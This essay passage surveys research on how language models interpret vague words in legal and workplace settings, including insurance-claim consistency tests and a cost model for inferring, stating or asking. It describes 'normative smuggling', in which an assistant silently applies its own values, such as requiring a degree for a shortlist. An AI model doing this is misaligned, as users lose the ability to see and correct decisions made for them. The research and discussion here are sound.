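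The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but again varied less. Sometimes models treated "reasonable" almost as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these last findings suggestive and ask for more research. If confirmed, the findings would matter to a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to decide what "reasonable notice" is, since tenant and landlord have opposite interests in how long the notice should be.

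*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that people and models both gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations when judging negligence. But the models were more sensitive to the norms than people were.

A narrow spread of answers isn't always a fault, because a model that has to act must choose one number. It might choose the same sensible number every time, even if it has learned that people differ. But a user who sees only that number can't tell that people disagree, and asking again probably won't reveal it.

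### Is a trampoline landscaping?

In Alabama, a family hired the landscaper James Snell to sink a trampoline into their garden. He dug a pit, laid drains, built retaining walls with a wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wood. Her father sued Snell, whose insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping", a word it did not define.

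Kevin Newsom, one of the three appeal judges, asked chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?", according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). He argued that models learn from an enormous range of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people normally use a word.

Writing for the court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024) relied on Snell's application for the policy and did not decide what "landscaping" covered. The application had asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he lost even on the assumption that "landscaping" was ambiguous and that the court should read it in his favour. Insurance Journal's *Is Trampoline Job Landscape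 Work?* nevertheless reported that the programs suggested the job was landscaping and that the human judges believed otherwise.

The case therefore doesn't test whether the chatbots were right, but it does show that asking about a word's ordinary meaning can be very different from asking what a court has to decide. Landscapers typically build retaining walls and install drains. Assembling a trampoline is not typical landscaping work, or at least not obviously, and a general definition of "landscaping" doesn't settle whether a job that includes the walls and drains also includes the trampoline. As with Hart's vehicles, the doubt is about how a particular rule applies to a particular object.

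Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, also object that Newsom's argument overlooks the difference between using a word and describing its use. A model may have picked up the patterns in how people use "landscaping" but be unable to report them, just as a five-year-old can form plurals but can't state the rule. When someone asks a chatbot for a definition, the answer may draw more on dictionaries and online discussions of the word than on gardeners talking about their work. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues put their advice to judges in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*.

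### One insurance claim, nine questions

Purushothama and colleagues tested models on cases like Snell's. They used 138 invented insurance claims on which 1,338 Americans had already given their opinions, about 30 for each claim. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in the car. The researchers put each claim to 15 models in nine different wordings, such as these:

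- Is he covered by the insurance, yes or no?
- Is he covered by the insurance, no or yes?
- Do you agree that he is not covered?
- Do you disagree that he is covered?

The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a model with a fixed interpretation of "accessories" should have given equivalent answers across all nine wordings. This happened in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 claims. With the plainest wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 claims. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave equivalent answers to at least eight of the nine wordings for only 68 claims, about half.

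Some of the wordings, such as "Do you disagree that he is not covered?", would confuse many people too, and the human participants did not have to answer that one. Leaving out the four wordings that most often produced odd answers helped, but the models were still consistent only a third of the time. Swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" sometimes affected the answers, though it should not have. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could keep rewording a question until a chatbot gave the desired answer.

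They also compared the strength of each model's preference for "covered" with the proportion of people who said "covered". With the wording that worked best for it, GPT-4 accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of about 0.77). The best open model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, accounted for 52 per cent, and most of the others for less than 30 per cent. When the researchers used people's answers to set the best cut-off for GPT-4, it matched the majority on 83 per cent of the claims, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

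GPT-4 misjudged an insurance claim in which a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins the walls below. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". The researchers told the models to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bath is plainly inside the house, so this instruction may have steered GPT-4 away from the harder question of whether paint counts as "water".

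These results come from older models, most of which had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, to test Newsom's idea that a huge amount of text is enough. Schneider and Anastasopoulos say that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording and agree with people to some extent, but still occasionally give implausible answers. LegIT's publication list, *Academic Research*, includes a 2026 paper by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider on models that reason step by step before answering. According to its title, such models "are more robust, but can diverge from human consensus". This matters because consistent answers are more persuasive, even when they are wrong.

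None of these tests includes the newest models. The most recent models that Petridis and colleagues tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and their study is about probability words, not insurance. Newer models are probably more consistent, but we can't assume they also agree more closely with people.

### The case for consulting a model anyway

A judge who does not ask a chatbot usually relies on intuition and a dictionary. Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in one case out of six makes a model useless for this purpose. But a judge's intuition can also differ from the majority's. If people split 70 to 30 on a claim, a person chosen at random will side with the majority only 70 per cent of the time. People can also pick the dictionary definition that suits them, since there are several dictionaries and each lists several senses of a word.

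The comparison is fairer to the model on claims that divide people than on claims like the one about the paint, where a randomly chosen person would have had an 83 per cent chance of siding with the majority.

Surveys would be better than either, but collecting thirty opinions on every disputed word takes time and money. Some supporters therefore argue that a model only needs to be better than the existing tools. Judge Newsom made a more modest claim in a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", describing models as a possible supplement to dictionaries. Patel and colleagues quote his overall verdict on the usefulness of models as "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

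In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) proposes that judges make use of the variation in models' answers. A judge would generate many answers about a word's ordinary meaning and sort them into patterns, hoping to notice an aspect of the question that nobody had considered. For Snell's trampoline, one group of answers might focus on plants and another on the shape of the ground. Schneider and Anastasopoulos also see some value in using models to suggest arguments for and against a reading, if a person checks them.

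*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that interpreting a law means more than predicting what people would say about its words, and that accuracy alone does not make a prediction a legitimate decision. This seems right about courts, which have to give reasons to the people they rule against. The objection has less force for everyday instructions, because a household assistant that correctly predicts what its owner meant by "empty" has done most of what the owner could ask.

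### Settling a contested word without saying so

In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". Its staff asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reading every one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses this as an example of what it calls *ambiguity collapse*, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the discussion people would normally have to work out what the term should mean.

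Their definition excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "bank" in a sentence about a loan. It includes words with several meanings and words with unclear boundaries. "Harmful" has both problems, because it can concern bodies, feelings or reputations, and it is unclear how badly someone's feelings must be hurt for the word to apply.

People also settle what such words mean all the time, often without saying so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more about models. A single model answers a huge number of people, so its interpretations spread. Users tend to treat its answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's. And a court or medical body that settles a word's meaning, unlike a model, usually leaves a record of who decided and why, so people can appeal.

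Suppose a manager tells an assistant, "Give me a shortlist of the qualified applicants." Some have a degree but no experience, and others have ten years' experience but no degree. If the assistant requires a degree without saying so, the manager never learns that there was a choice to make. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call one version of this *normative smuggling*, in which the model's values replace the user's while the result looks neutral. They also worry about *interpretive lock-in*. If next year's assistant learns from this year's shortlists, "qualified" may come to require a degree without anyone deciding that it should.

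The manager may not have had a view about degrees when giving the order, just as Wittgenstein's speaker had not thought about dice. In that case there is no intended reading for the assistant to discover, so inference can't be defended on the usual ground that a good guess gives people what they meant.

The paper offers arguments and examples but does not measure how often these harms occur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. Someone who wants the fridge emptied before a holiday would not want an assistant to debate what "empty" means.

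Evidence is mixed on whether different models interpret words the same way. Patel and colleagues found little variety in models' judgments about "reasonable". But in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether responses complied with various rules for AI systems, and for 20 of the rules they failed to agree in more than half of the cases. Agreement was among the lowest for a rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

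The models may differ less than that figure suggests, because one dissenter out of five was enough to count as disagreement. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, all five would give the usual answer only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Disagreement is awkward for users because the meaning of a rule then depends on which company's model they happen to be using. Agreement is awkward too, since users then have no easy way to find out that another reading exists.

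### Infer, state or ask

An assistant that has to act on an uncertain word can infer the most likely reading and say nothing, act on that reading and state it, or ask before acting. The best policy depends on the chance of being wrong, the harm if it is, and how much of the speaker's time each policy takes. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best reading is right and *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong one. Let *q* be the cost of answering a question and *s* the cost of reading a short statement. Finally, let *d* be the chance that the speaker notices a wrong reading in the statement in time to correct it. The expected losses are:

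- Infer: (1 − p) × L
- State: s + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L
- Ask: q

The table applies these to three orders from the manager. The numbers are invented, with *L* = 10, *s* = 0.2 and *q* = 1 throughout.

| Order | p | d | Infer | State | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "List the applicants from Leeds" | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| "Shortlist the qualified applicants" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
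| "Send rejections to the unqualified applicants now" | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

For the first order, any remark about what "from Leeds" means would waste the manager's time. For the shortlist, the assistant should state its reading, perhaps by writing "I counted only applicants with a degree" at the top. For the rejections, it should ask before sending the letters, because the manager would read a statement too late to prevent a mistake.

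The same reasoning applies here as to the laboratory helper, who should ask what "clean" means. But a model can also choose a meaning, do the work and say which meaning it used. This is often the best option because much office and software work is easy to redo. For example, a coding agent can add a line saying that it took "finished" to mean that the existing tests pass.

Stating which reading the assistant chose helps only if people read the statement. In the second row, the manager has to catch at least 60 per cent of the wrong readings for a statement to work better than a question. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues are right that users treat a polished answer as final, the manager may catch fewer. A long list of assumptions would reduce the number further, so an assistant should probably mention only the ones that changed the result.

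Asking the speaker what they mean doesn't always help, because they may not have an answer ready. A manager asked "What do you mean by 'qualified'?" may offer another vague phrase, such as "suitable for the job". A specific question, such as "Do you want to include people with ten years' experience and no degree?", is easier to answer, and the manager then makes a decision that the assistant would otherwise have made alone.

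The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows *p*. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating a model's probability for an answer as its confidence that the answer is correct. On the claim about the paint, for example, GPT-4 leaned heavily towards "covered", while most people said the opposite. An assistant with such a strong and mistaken preference would conclude that it didn't need to ask.

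Inconsistent answers might be a better warning sign. An assistant could ask itself about a word in several wordings and check with the user only when its answers conflict. If GPT-4 had done this and required the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings, it would have settled 68 of the insurance claims alone and asked about the other 70, which is a lot of questions. The method would also miss errors when a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

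Most tests of word meaning don't let a model say that a word is ambiguous. Petridis and colleagues accepted only a single number. Purushothama and colleagues required a yes or a no, although the people who judged the same claims could answer "can't decide". An exception is a 138-item insurance test in *Thomson* (2026), which allows the answer "it's ambiguous" and counts it as correct when human voters disagreed strongly. A model can therefore score well by recognising that people disagree, which is the main thing it needs to know before deciding whether to ask for clarification.

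Tabach's experiment offers a little direct evidence, because the model could reply in words instead of changing the figure. When the architects already spent 89 per cent of their time on innovation, the model replied without changing the figure in 121 of 300 runs, usually pointing out that the allocations had to add up to 100. It always changed the figure for the weaker words and usually for "drastically", but never for several of the other strong words.

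OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification when the answer could change the outcome, which is a better policy. But this is the company's description of its own product, and it concerns instructions in general rather than the meanings of single words.

The more telling runs in Tabach's experiment are the ones in which the model did not stop to ask a question. It was told that architects should spend "slightly more time on innovation", but not how much they spent already, and it set the figure at 50 per cent all 30 times. Without knowing the current figure, it could make the increase slight only by luck. If the architects had been spending 10 per cent of their time on innovation, the model would have multiplied that by five. The manager could have supplied the current figure in a few seconds.
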